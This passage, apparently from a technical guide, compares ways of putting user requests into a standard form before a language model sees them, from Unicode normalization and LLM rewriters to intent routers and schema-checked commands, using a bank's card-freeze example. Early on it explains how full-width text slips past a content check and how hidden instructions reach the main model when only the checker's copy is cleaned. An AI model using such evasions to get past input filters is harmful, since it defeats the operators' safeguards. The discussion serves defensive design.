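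Suppose the check searches for a forbidden phrase, and somebody types it in full-width letters, the wide versions of the Latin alphabet found in East Asian text. The check finds no match, NFKC then converts the full-width letters to ordinary ones, and the main model receives the phrase the bank wanted to block. GCVE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, a list of known vulnerabilities, includes a case from July 2026. Auth.js, which handles logins for websites, validated email addresses before normalizing them, so a look-alike of the @ sign could pass validation.

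*Is Unicode Safe?* observes that programmers working on a large system may not know that a later step normalizes the text. With language models, that step can be inside the tokenizer. Of the tokenizers Altıntaş and colleagues compared, GPT-4o's and Llama 3.2's don't normalize, Qwen 3's applies NFC, and XGLM's applies NFKC. XGLM's tokenizer would therefore convert the full-width phrase to ordinary letters before it reached the model, even if the bank had no normalization step of its own.

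The bank can also make the opposite mistake of cleaning only the content check's copy of a message. If the check approves that copy but passes on the original, the main model receives any hidden instructions that the cleaning removed.

The original text is still worth keeping as evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing it with the normalized text and recording what the clean-up removed. A customer asking to freeze a card has no reason to include hundreds of invisible characters, so the bank may want to look more closely at a request that contains them, even if the remaining words are harmless.

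## Free-text rewriting by a second model

A rewriter can respond to meaning, so unlike character normalization, it can give differently worded requests to freeze a card more similar wording. But it writes a new sentence each time, so nobody can prove in advance what it will produce.

### How a rewriter completes a request

A rewriter usually receives three pieces of text: instructions from the developers, the conversation so far and the user's new message. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, a study of chat prompts from Microsoft and the University of Maryland, express this as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

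u′ = R(u, H, P)

A rewriter R takes the new message u, the conversation history H and a template P that contains the instructions, and produces a rewritten message u′. The main model then answers u′ instead of u.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "When does the Leeds branch open on Monday?" The assistant answers, and the customer types "and on Tuesday?" The rewriter completes the request in three steps:

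1. The bank's software assembles the input. It starts with fixed instructions, such as "Rewrite the last message so that it makes sense on its own. Keep all names, numbers and dates. Do not answer it." It then adds the question about Monday, the assistant's answer and the new message.
2. The rewriter generates its output one token at a time. A good output would be "When does the Leeds branch open on Tuesday?"
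3. The software removes any extra text, such as "Here is the rewritten question:", and passes the rest to the main model or to a search of the bank's help pages.

If the customer had first asked "How much did I spend on Monday?", the second model should rewrite the same three words as a question about Tuesday's spending. The right rewrite therefore depends on the conversation as well as the message, just as the meaning of "last month" depends on the date.

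Some rewriters don't receive the conversation. Cloudflare's *System prompt* describes one of the company's search products, in which the rewriter receives only its instructions and the user's query. It couldn't complete a follow-up such as "and on Tuesday?" The sample instructions ask for synonyms and technical terms, and turn a question about fixing a flat bike tire into search words that include "puncture", "patch" and "inner tube". The rewritten query goes only to the search. The model that writes the answer receives the user's original question and the documents the search found.

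Developers can also ask the rewriter for more than a new prompt. Sarkar and colleagues had it first rate each prompt as needing no changes, some changes or heavy changes. If it proposed a rewrite, it also had to list any information it had added and rate how plausible each addition was. They told it in capital letters not to answer the prompt, but it sometimes carried out the request anyway. For example, when a user's prompt began with "modify:", it modified the user's text instead of rewriting the prompt. The rewriter receives the developers' and the user's commands in the same input, and it can follow the user's by mistake.

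### Image prompts

Image generators have some of the best-documented rewriters. When OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the rewriting added detail to vague requests. It also enforced policy by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms, and describing a more varied range of people when the user hadn't said what they looked like.

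Microsoft sold access to DALL·E 3 through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that Azure rewrote every prompt and that developers couldn't turn this off. Azure returned the new text in a field called revised_prompt, so developers could see it. In Microsoft's example, the six words "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a description of more than 80 words, with a setting sun, the Space Needle, the blue water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. A user who wanted a different time of day, such as noon, would have had to specify it in the prompt.

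Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026, and OpenAI ended developer access to DALL·E 2 and 3 on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI removed what remained of DALL·E from ChatGPT later that year, as Notebookcheck reported. Google had a similar rewriter for its Imagen models. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes it as on by default, but developers could turn it off. They received the rewritten text only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words. Google discontinued Imagen's image service on 30 June 2026, according to a third-party developer's notes on cljdoc.

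According to OpenAI's current documentation for its image tool, a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.5, still revises the user's prompt automatically, and the tool still returns a revised_prompt field. The example request is for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter. It also describes both animals as cute and friendly and asks for a "heartwarming" style, neither of which the user mentioned.

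Developers can sometimes choose whether a second model rewrites a prompt. OpenAI also lets them send a prompt directly to an image model, but its *Image generation* guide recommends the version with a general-purpose model for conversations. Like "and on Tuesday?", a follow-up such as "Now make it look realistic", an example in OpenAI's documentation, makes sense only with the earlier request. Venice's *Prompt Enhancement* describes another current product that rewrites a prompt only if the developer switches the feature on.

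### Why rewriting alone doesn't produce a canonical form

Nothing in the way a rewriter works makes it give every request in an intended class the same form. Given the three customers' messages about freezing a card, it might produce:

- "Please freeze my debit card. I cannot find it."
- "I have misplaced my debit card. Please put a temporary hold on it."
- "Please freeze my card, which I may have left in a taxi."

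All of these are clear and accurate, so an instruction to write clearly and preserve the meaning doesn't determine which one the rewriter should produce.

Some of the variation is random. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Microsoft warned developers that Azure's rewriting was non-deterministic, so the same prompt could lead to many different images.

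Suppose that for one particular message, the bank's rewriter produces three different texts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the customer sends exactly the same message twice, the probability of getting the same text both times is:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

So c isn't even a function in the sense defined earlier, because one request x can have several forms.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, which removes most of this randomness. But the three customers' messages are still different inputs, so the model may rewrite them differently.

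*WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many acceptable rewrites a request can have. It describes a rewriter for video searches in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The rewriter was tested on searches that had led to no clicks, after which the user had typed a better query. An AI judge found the rewriter's version consistent with what the user wanted in about 84% of these cases, but that version matched the user's new query exactly in only about 26%. Most of the acceptable rewrites therefore differed from the user's wording, even though the last stage of training had rewarded only exact matches and correct decisions to leave a query unchanged. The test didn't compare the rewrites of several paraphrases with each other, so it doesn't measure consistency directly.

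The bank could instead write one approved sentence for each intended class and tell the rewriter to use only those. The rewriter would then choose from a fixed list, so a short label would work as well as a sentence.

A rewriter can still be useful without producing a canonical form, because it can make requests more alike in the ways that matter most. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, messy typing lowered the models' accuracy by several points, while clean paraphrases usually lowered it much less. If those results carry over to bank requests, rewriting "pls put a hold on my card cant find it" as any correctly spelled sentence may help, even if the wording varies between runs.

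### Measuring how much variation remains

A team can measure this by running many wordings of the same request through the rewriter and counting the distinct outputs. Ideally, the wordings come from real customers, since a language model's paraphrases may be tidier than the messages people type. Before counting, the team should standardize capitalization and spacing in the outputs so that a stray space doesn't count as a new text.

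If n different wordings produce d distinct outputs, a simple measure of the reduction is:

reduction = (n − d) / (n − 1)

This equals 1 if every wording produces the same text and 0 if they all produce different ones. With 20 wordings and 10 distinct outputs, it is 10/19, or about 0.53.

The count leaves out how often each text occurs. Ten distinct outputs could mean that 11 of the 20 wordings produced the same sentence and the other nine each produced their own, or that each of the ten sentences occurred twice. The consistency measure from earlier distinguishes these cases because it counts matching pairs. Of the 190 possible pairs, 55 (29%) match in the first case and 10 (5%) in the second. A cache would be much more useful in the first case.

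To find out how much of the variation is random, the team can also run one wording 20 times. If those runs produce eight distinct texts, lowering the temperature should help. If they all produce the same text, while 20 different wordings produce ten distinct texts, the differences come from the customers' wording and a lower temperature won't remove them.

To check for over-merging, the team should run "How do I freeze my card?" and "Cancel my card" through the same rewriter and confirm that their outputs differ from the outputs for requests to freeze a card. It should also check what the main model does with the outputs. If ten different rewrites all lead to the same call to the freeze function, the remaining variation may be harmless.

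### Does rewriting improve the results?

The main experiments on rewriters measured whether the final result got better. Their findings conflict, partly because the experiments started with very different requests.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of a rewriter hindering users. In December 2023, the researchers asked people to write prompts that would reproduce a target image as closely as possible, and analyzed data from 1,893 of them. Each participant wrote at least ten prompts, and the participants with the best results earned a bonus that tripled their pay. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with its usual GPT-4 rewriting. No participant knew that a rewriter might change their prompts.

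Software then scored how similar each generated image was to the target. On average, DALL·E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2. With rewriting, its advantage was only 0.0069. The share of the advantage that rewriting removed was therefore:

1 − 0.0069/0.0164 ≈ 0.58

The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 40% to 76%. The figure may be too low, because the researchers suppressed rewriting with a hidden instruction that didn't always work, so some prompts in the "no rewriting" group changed as well. It is also a share of DALL·E 3's full advantage, which was modest at about 0.19 standard deviations.

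The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The rewriter also seems to have interfered with participants learning to write better prompts. About half of DALL·E 3's advantage came from the model itself, and half from participants adapting their prompts to it, for instance by writing longer descriptions. Prompts written for DALL·E 2 gained 0.0084 when the researchers later ran them on DALL·E 3 without rewriting. Participants who used DALL·E 3 through the rewriter gained slightly less, even though they could see its results and adjust.

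Copying a particular picture is a hard test for a rewriter that adds attractive details. Somebody who types "a birthday card for my aunt" has no exact picture in mind and may welcome the additions. The experiment is weak evidence about such requests, and both models are no longer available. But a request to a bank is more like the copying task, because the customer wants one particular thing and has no use for added details.

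Rewriting causes a similar problem for search queries that are already well written. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, March 2026) tested a rewriter on 648 questions about finance. The rewriter was Ministral 8B, a small language model instructed to preserve the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. An embedding-based search then looked for answers among 57,000 documents. Kotte scored each search from 0 to 1, with higher scores if the relevant documents appeared near the top of the first ten results.

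Rewriting made 225 queries (34.7%) worse and 122 (18.8%) better, and the other 301 hardly changed. The average score fell from 0.500 to 0.448. Randomness wasn't the main cause, since the average was still only 0.460 with the temperature at zero. Using GPT-4o mini as the rewriter gave 0.461. Even always choosing the better of the original and the rewrite would have raised the average only to 0.530, a gain of 0.030 compared with the loss of 0.052 from rewriting every query.

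The same rewriter seemed to help on a set of 50 queries about COVID-19, improving results for 30 and worsening them for 16. The documents mostly used the name "COVID-19", but people writing queries used several names for the disease and the virus. When the rewriter replaced "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19" in a query about severe infections, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The average gain was only marginally significant because there were so few queries. Rewriting made no measurable difference on a third collection, which consisted of scientific claims.

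Nearly all the rewrites replaced at least one word, whether they helped or not. According to Kotte, whether a rewrite helped depended on whether the new words were closer to the ones in the documents. The COVID-19 example is a small case of canonicalization. The rewriter replaced a less common name with the standard one, which worked because the documents already used the standard name. For the finance questions, the rewriter often replaced the standard term with a different one.

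Sarkar and colleagues report results much more favourable to rewriting, but they chose prompts that had already failed. They searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations for signs of user dissatisfaction and took the prompts that had led to the disappointing responses. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt and answered its own version. When GPT-4o also judged the responses, it preferred the new one in about 80% of cases and the original in 19%.

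This probably overstates the benefit of the rewriting, because the new response came from a different run, and often a different model, from the one that had disappointed the user. To see how much the answering model mattered, the researchers gave rewrites by Llama 3 8B to two models. The judge preferred the new response 36% of the time when Llama answered and 59% when GPT-4o did. A fairer test would have had the same model answer both the original prompt and the rewrite.

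The judge, GPT-4o, also gave extreme ratings more often than people did. In a sample of 100 conversations, it chose one of the two most extreme ratings 82% of the time. Human raters did so 12% of the time, and they rated the responses equally good in 23% of cases. When they had a preference, they agreed moderately well with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's success rate was 83% in conversations of at least five turns and 78% in shorter ones. This difference is harder to explain by the choice of answering model. A longer history probably helps a rewriter work out what the user wants.

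Translation is also a kind of rewriting, and it can help in some languages and hurt in others. *Rewrite What Matters* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested several methods on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.2% of the problems correctly from the original text and 68.7% after translation into English. Translation raised its score in Russian from 72.0% to 84.4% but lowered it in Telugu from 37.6% to 33.2%. In a separate reading test, translation lowered the score in Hindi from 60.8% to 52.8%. The translations may have lost information that the model needed.

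The researchers' own rewriter, mRewriter-R1, handles each problem in three stages, which deal with the language, the structure and then the meaning. At each stage, it chooses one of a few operations for that problem, such as translating only the key terms, separating the facts from the question or clarifying an ambiguous word. During training, it received a reward when the other model solved the rewritten problem correctly.

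With this rewriter, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 73.9%. Of 2,750 answers, 402 changed from wrong to right and 110 from right to wrong. That is a net gain of 10.6 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between the average accuracies. The rewriter also helped a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both models are now old, and a leading model of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes for the rewriter to correct.

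A version trained to rewrite freely, without the list of operations, scored 64.9%, slightly below the model with no rewriter. This suggests that a rewriter is easier to train when it can make only a few kinds of changes. Free rewriting might still help in other setups, because the training had broken down in this one, and a ready-made model with good instructions might have done better.

WeChat's rewriter is the only one of these that researchers tested on people using a live product. During a ten-day trial, users clicked on about 3% more results and reworded their searches 2.4% less often. The comparison group already had an older rewriter, so the trial shows that the new one is better but doesn't show whether rewriting is better than leaving searches alone. The new rewriter changes only 42% of searches. Rewriting can also be fast. The model writes about eight tokens per query, and the new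 system added only 16 milliseconds to a search.

### Ways for a rewrite to go wrong

Free text gives a format check almost nothing to work with. A rewriter can return a fluent, polite sentence that asks for the wrong thing, and it will look no different from a correct one. These valid but wrong forms include several kinds of error:

| Error | Original request | Rewrite | Problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
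| Added assumption | How does "taking over payments" work? | Asks about the process "in e-commerce platforms" | The question was about personal finance | Kotte |
| Narrowed scope | Tax: 1099 paper form | Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions | The relevant document covers 1099 forms in general, not the NEC version | Kotte |
| Replaced term | Asks whether it is possible to "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA, a US retirement account | Asks how to "rollover" the stock | The relevant document uses only "transfer" | Kotte |
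| Changed task | Crepe cake | A search for recipes | The user wanted videos of people eating the cake | Ren and colleagues |

In all three of Kotte's examples, the search score fell to zero.

A rewriter often can't make an unclear request clear without adding assumptions. When Sarkar and colleagues checked 100 rewrites by hand, they found possible assumptions in 74, and rated them very plausible in 65% of those cases. But they found no clear link between how plausible an assumption was and whether the response improved. Assuming that the user had Excel 2016, for example, led to a worse response. At the bank, a rewriter might turn the message about the taxi into "My card has been stolen. Please freeze it." This is a reasonable guess, but reporting a theft might start a fraud investigation that the customer doesn't need.

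OpenAI found a related problem in early versions of DALL·E 3. The rewriter was supposed to describe people more specifically, but it sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

When the rewriter narrows a request, the mistake can be harder to notice because everything in the answer may be true. If a customer asks "What happens if I lose my card?" and the rewriter inserts "debit", the answer may be correct for debit cards but useless to somebody who has lost a credit card.

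Replacing a term can make a search miss the right document or lead the main model to take the wrong action. One of Kotte's queries asked whether doing your "homework" on stocks makes sense. The rewriter changed this to a more formal question about independent research. The meaning was much the same, but the relevant document used the phrase "doing your homework", and the search no longer found it. A person comparing the two questions would probably see nothing wrong. Searches of the bank's help pages could fail in the same way if the pages use "freeze" and the rewriter changes it to "suspend". It would be worse if the rewriter changed it to "block" and the bank used that word for permanent cancellation, because the main model might then cancel the card.

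A rewriter can change the task even when it has evidence for the change. Ren and colleagues distinguish between hallucination, where the rewriter adds something that neither the query nor the user's history supports, and intent drift, where the history supports the addition but the user wants something else this time. The "crepe cake" rewrite is an example of intent drift.

On searches that needed rewriting, their model drifted from the user's intent in about 5.4% of cases and hallucinated in about 2.4%. An older rewriter of the same size drifted in 16.5% and hallucinated in 6.4%. So the history that a rewriter needs to complete "and on Tuesday?" can also mislead it, and in these tests that happened more often than hallucination. An automated check that only looked for each added detail in the history would miss intent drift.

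The user's history is still useful. When someone searched for "anggwe", WeChat's rewriter used the person's interest in materials science to correct it to "angew", the usual abbreviation for a chemistry journal. The comparison system returned videos about Engwe electric bikes.

Safety rules can also change the task. Sarkar and colleagues found that when a user asked for explicit or inappropriate writing, the rewriter often turned the request into an acceptable but different one. DALL·E 3's rewriter did this by design when it removed a public figure's name. A company may have good reasons for such a rule, but if the rewriter applies it silently, the main model answers a request the user never made and has no chance to refuse the original.

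Not every mistake fits one of these types. One WeChat user searched for "education account" after looking for the account of a particular city's education bureau. The rewriter correctly added "bureau" but left out the city. The comparison system ranked that bureau's videos first and second, but with the rewrite, its account did not appear in the first six results.

Sarkar and colleagues' raters judged that 74 of the 100 rewrites strongly preserved the user's intent and 21 somewhat preserved it, and they rated the other 5 lower. The raters were the paper's own authors, and the prompts had already caused trouble, so the error rate for ordinary requests could be quite different. Qi and colleagues report that more than 95% of their rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.9 to the original. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, since PayPal's system often gave "revenue growth"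 and "revenue decline" an even higher similarity.

Stricter instructions reduce the damage. Kotte compared three versions on the finance questions. When the rewriter could expand and clarify freely, it made 42.4% of the queries worse. With the standard instructions, it made 35.3% worse, counting even tiny losses. The strictest version required it to keep all technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms exactly as they were and to add no new constraints. That version is a sensible minimum for a bank, although it still made 23.6% of the queries worse.

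A search engine can limit the remaining damage by searching with both the rewrite and the original query, as WeChat does. If the rewrite is wrong, the user may see a few irrelevant videos among the useful ones. A bank's assistant can't act on both versions when it has to choose between freezing a card and cancelling it.

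## Fixed lists of intents and structured commands

A rewriter can return any sentence, so software can check almost nothing about its output. The bank can make checking easier by deciding in advance which forms the layer may produce. The loosest form is a short phrase that a model writes in the style of the developers' examples. An intent router is stricter because it must pick a label from a closed list. A structured command has separate fields, such as an action and a card, and software checks each field against a set of rules called a schema.

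For the message about the taxi, the three designs might produce:

| Design | Form | Number of possible forms | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided phrase | "request card freeze" | Unlimited | Whether the developers defined this phrase |
| Intent router | FREEZE_CARD | One per label on the list | Whether the label is on the list |
| Structured command | action: freeze; card: 4417 | Every allowed combination of values | Whether each value is allowed, and whether the customer has this card |

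### Short phrases guided by examples

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that runs between the user and the main model and turns user requests into short phrases. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call these phrases canonical forms in *NeMo Guardrails*, although two requests with the same meaning can get different phrases. In one of their examples, for an assistant that answers questions about a US jobs report, "What is this month's unemployment rate?" becomes "ask about headline numbers".

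At the bank, the toolkit would work like this:

1. The developers store example messages, each with a phrase. "Freeze my debit card" might have the phrase "request card freeze", and "How do I freeze my card?" might have "ask how to freeze a card".
2. When the customer writes about the taxi, an embedding model finds the five stored messages that are most similar.
3. The software gives a language model a description of the assistant, a sample conversation, the five examples and the current conversation. With the temperature at zero, the model writes a phrase for the new message, ideally "request card freeze".
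4. If the developers have written a script for that phrase, which the toolkit calls a flow, the software follows it and calls the freeze function. If no flow matches, the model works out the next step itself.
5. The model writes the reply.

The fourth step makes the toolkit flexible. Rebedea and colleagues expect an assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets to improvise a similar one when somebody wants a flight. But the model might also describe the taxi message as "request temporary card hold", which is accurate but may not match any flow. The assistant might still freeze the card, though the bank's script would no longer ensure that it does.

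The researchers tested the toolkit on 231 messages to a bank, three for each of 77 intents. They scored the phrases in two ways, first requiring an exact match with the developers' phrase and then accepting one that was similar enough:

| Model | Correct, exact match | Correct, similar match |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% |
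| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% |

These models are now very old, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The gap between the columns is more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to use its own phrases even when given examples, and more than half of its apparent errors disappeared when a similar phrase counted as correct, so it had mostly interpreted and split those messages correctly. Matching by similarity can also accept a wrong intent, since "request card freeze" and "request card replacement" are similar phrases for different requests.

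Some wrong phrases still led to the right next step. With exact matching, text-davinci-003 got 77% of the phrases right but chose the right next step for 83% of the messages.

The same model's score fell from 77% to 65% when the developers stored only three examples per phrase, and to 50% with one. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples. If every stored freeze request contains the word "freeze" or "block", the search may not find any of them for the message about the taxi. The model would then have to write a phrase using five irrelevant examples as a guide. In NVIDIA's documented default configuration, the search has no minimum similarity, so it doesn't screen out poor matches.

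Developers can also limit the phrases to a fixed set. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config* lists a setting that skips the language model and assigns the phrase by similarity alone. Developers can set a minimum similarity and name a fallback phrase for messages below it. Skipping the model also saves time and money. In the 2023 version, the full process took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply, because the phrase, the next step and the reply each needed a call to the model.

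### Labels from a closed list

An intent router assigns each message a label from a fixed list. A bank's developers might define five labels (FREEZE_CARD, REPLACE_CARD, CANCEL_CARD, CARD_HELP and OTHER) and describe each in a sentence. A model reads the customer's message and picks one, and the software rejects any other output. Twenty wordings of a request can therefore produce at most five forms, whereas a rewriter could produce 20.

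The descriptions need as much care as the labels. The description "The customer wants to stop payments temporarily" covers the message about the taxi, although the customer never wrote "freeze". But if the description of REPLACE_CARD begins "The customer has lost a card", the message fits both labels, and different wordings of the same request may get different labels.

Developers often build routers with tool calling, which lets a model choose from a list of software functions. Each function has a name and a description, and the model outputs the name of the one to run. In a router, each function stands for a way of handling the message.

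### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's GOV.UK Chat has a router of this kind. The service answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and driving, using guidance from the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the router uses tool calling to distinguish between intents such as greetings ("Hi, how are you?"), requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer.

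The label determines what the system does next. For a genuine question, the system searches about 100,000 pages for relevant passages, and a model writes an answer based on them. GOV.UK Chat doesn't give advice, so it responds to a request for advice by suggesting a constructive way forward. The router also keeps the system from answering harmful or irrelevant messages. A greeting presumably needs only a short reply, with no search.

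During GOV.UK Chat's first public trial, some people phrased their questions in ways it couldn't answer with confidence, and in some cases they received no answer. The service has since added another response: it can ask a clarifying question if a message is ambiguous. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

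The team tests the router separately from the rest of the system. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an official record from October 2025, describes a set of test questions, each with its correct label. A testing program, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs one component at a time and compares its output with the expected output. This helps the team tell whether a bad answer came from the router, the search or the model that wrote it.

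The team scores classification with precision and recall. For requests for advice, precision is the share of messages with that label that really ask for advice. Recall is the share of all real requests for advice that get the label. Suppose a test contains 20 requests for advice. The router gives that label to 25 messages, and 18 of them deserve it:

Precision = 18/25 = 72%

Recall = 18/20 = 90%

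The seven messages that the router gave the label by mistake may include genuine questions that the system could have answered but won't. The router also missed two requests for advice, which the system may try to answer from the guidance.

Subject experts and automated tools also assess the final answers, and the share they rate as accurate rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how often the router picks the wrong label. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question.

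The system has other checks besides the router. Before it stores a question, it searches the text for patterns typical of personal data, such as an email address, a phone number or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the whole question and tells the user. *govuk-chat*, the developers' documentation, also describes a pass-or-fail check for attempts to trick the assistant into misbehaving, and checks on the finished answer. In the two trials, the checks stopped all 508 attempts to trick the assistant.

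The search for personal data looks for patterns in the text, such as the @ sign in an email address. Names and descriptions of somebody's illness have no such pattern, so they can get through. The models then process them like the rest of the question, and the team relies on the final checks to keep them out of the answer. The rule can also reject harmless questions. Somebody who pastes in a suspicious email address and asks whether it really belongs to the tax office would presumably have to ask again without it.

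A bank shouldn't copy this rule without changes. A customer may well type "freeze 4929 1234 5678 9012", and rejecting the message would delay an urgent request. The bank could instead mask most of the number before a model receives the text, and use the last four digits to find the card.

The Government Digital Service made GOV.UK Chat available to everyone with the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the first weeks. Earlier trials had involved more than 10,000 people and 26,000 questions. By March 2027, the service plans to update the architecture and add agentic loops, in which a model typically works through several steps before finishing an answer.

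### When the main model still reads the original

The router chooses a strategy without replacing the user's question. According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice *GOV.UK Chat*, the model that writes the answer receives the question and extracts from the guidance. Two people who ask about the same childcare benefit in different words can get the same label but different answers. The search also starts from the user's question and matches meaning rather than exact words. The Government Digital Service says this handles different phrasings well, apart from some edge cases.

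A perfectly consistent router ensures only that both questions go to the same part of the system, which may still answer them differently. Ryt Bank's classifier has the same limitation.

This is the only sensible design for GOV.UK Chat, because no short list of labels could cover everything people ask the government, and the answer has to depend on details that a label would leave out. For freezing a card, the bank has a choice. If FREEZE_CARD triggers the freeze function directly, every message with that label has the same effect, whatever its wording. If the label only tells the main model which instructions to follow, the wording can still affect whether the card gets frozen.

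The bank could use the label to trigger the freeze, then have the main model read the original message, including any mention of danger, to write the reply. The customer's wording would still affect the reply, but not whether the bank freezes the card.

### Structured commands

FREEZE_CARD doesn't specify which card to freeze. A structured command does, because it has a field for each detail that the software needs. Suppose that the customer who left a card in a taxi has only one card, which ends in 4417. The layer might fill in this record:

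| Field | What the schema allows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| action | freeze, unfreeze, replace or cancel | freeze |
| card | four digits | 4417 |
| end_date | a future date, or empty | empty |

The customer never typed 4417, so the layer has to receive a list of the customer's cards along with the message. The end date is empty because "until I get it back" doesn't give one.

Software then checks each field of the record against the schema, which would reject an action called "pause" or a card number with five digits. Next, it checks the bank's data to confirm that the customer has an active card ending in 4417. If both checks pass, the software can call the freeze function without another model interpreting the request.

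The more fields a record has, the more ways the layer can record the same kind of request. If the record had a free-text field for the reason, one message might produce "lost", another "can't find it" and a third "left in taxi". The bank would again have three forms for one kind of request. It should leave out any field that doesn't affect how it handles the request, and use short lists of allowed values for the others. It also needs one rule for empty fields, because software that compares text would treat a record with an empty end date as different from one that omits the field.

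### Why a schema check accepts a wrong command

Consider three mistakes the layer could make with the taxi message:

- It sets the action to "cancel", so the bank permanently cancels a card that the customer expects to get back.
- It sets the end date to tomorrow, so the card starts working again while it may still be in the taxi.
- It sets the action to "unfreeze", which leaves the card working.

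The first two records are wrong but pass every check described above. The third also passes the schema, although a rule that only a frozen card can be unfrozen would reject it.

Tightening the schema can't solve this, because the check receives only the record and not the customer's message. Suppose a customer with card 4417 writes, "Please cancel my card for good," and the layer produces the record "cancel card 4417". The record is right, so the check has to accept it. If the same customer writes about the taxi instead and the layer produces the same record by mistake, the check has to accept it again because its input is identical.

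This kind of check can therefore reject a record only if no message from that customer at that moment could justify it. It is still useful because it stops the layer from freezing a card that doesn't exist. To catch the other mistakes, the bank has to compare the record with the original message or ask the customer to confirm it.

### A test with database questions

Bindschaedler's study of business-data questions shows how large this problem can be. Its structured record, called a signature, has fields for measures (such as the sum of sales), groupings, filters, the time window, sorting, row limits and conditions on the totals. The system accepts questions in English and in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Ordinary code converts SQL into a signature by fixed rules. For English, a language model fills in the fields using a description of the database and a list of permitted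 terms.

The software then checks that every column exists, that the time window has actual dates and that the database has only one way to connect the tables involved. It sorts the signature's contents and computes a short fingerprint of the signature. If the cache already holds a result with the same fingerprint, the user gets that result.

The main test used 45 different questions, each with 21 versions in SQL and 10 hand-written paraphrases in English, for a total of 1,395 queries. The cache could reuse a result for 82% of them. The rate was 28% for a cache that compared the text of SQL queries and 56% for one that compared their grammatical structure, partly because neither could process English. A stronger baseline, which translated the English into SQL first, reached 77%.

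The signature cache produced no false hits (wrongly reused results), but neither did any of the other caches, including the simplest. The English paraphrases were also unambiguous, because Bindschaedler wrote them as controlled rewordings of questions whose meaning was already settled. The result shows that the cache works correctly when the signatures are right.

Unlike labels, structured fields let software work out how two requests relate to each other. A cache that holds monthly sales can add up three months to answer a question about a quarter. It does not do this with averages, because the average of three monthly averages can differ from the average for the quarter. On a set of queries that moved between levels of detail, this reuse raised the hit rate from 37% to 80%, again with no false hits.

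The results were much worse when the questions were less clear. On the 63 deliberately difficult questions, GPT-4o mini was right only 44.4% of the time, and its errors depended heavily on the type of ambiguity:

| What was ambiguous | Example | Questions | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a measure | "revenue" could be net or gross | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Time | "last month", with no current date | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
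| Category | "area" could be a zone or a borough | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Calculation | "average trips" could ask for an average or a count | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Several measures | One question asks for more than one figure | 15 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 63 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

The format checks caught only 5 of the 35 errors, all from questions that asked for several figures. They caught none of the 19 errors about time and category. "Zone" and "borough" are both real columns, so a signature with either one is valid.

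Claude 3.5 Haiku made fewer errors (25), but the checks caught none of them because it never produced an invalid signature. A schema check may catch no errors from a model that is better at following the format, even though the model still misinterprets many questions.

Bindschaedler also tested GPT-4o mini on 150 questions from BIRD, a public collection of questions that people wrote about databases, and it got 51.3% right. This is more worrying than the 44.4%, because the questions weren't chosen for their ambiguity. The synonyms, unstated dates and vague categories in them came from how people ordinarily write.

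Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. It might have learned in training that "revenue" usually means net revenue in a certain kind of database. But if the current date is missing, even a better model can only detect that and abstain.

### Trading coverage for precision

Bindschaedler's system can also abstain. The language model gives each signature a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the cache ignores signatures below a threshold. The score is only the model's own estimate, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the signature has a 90% chance of being right.

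Coverage here is the share of the 63 questions whose signatures the cache accepts, and precision is the share of accepted signatures that are right:

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Signatures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
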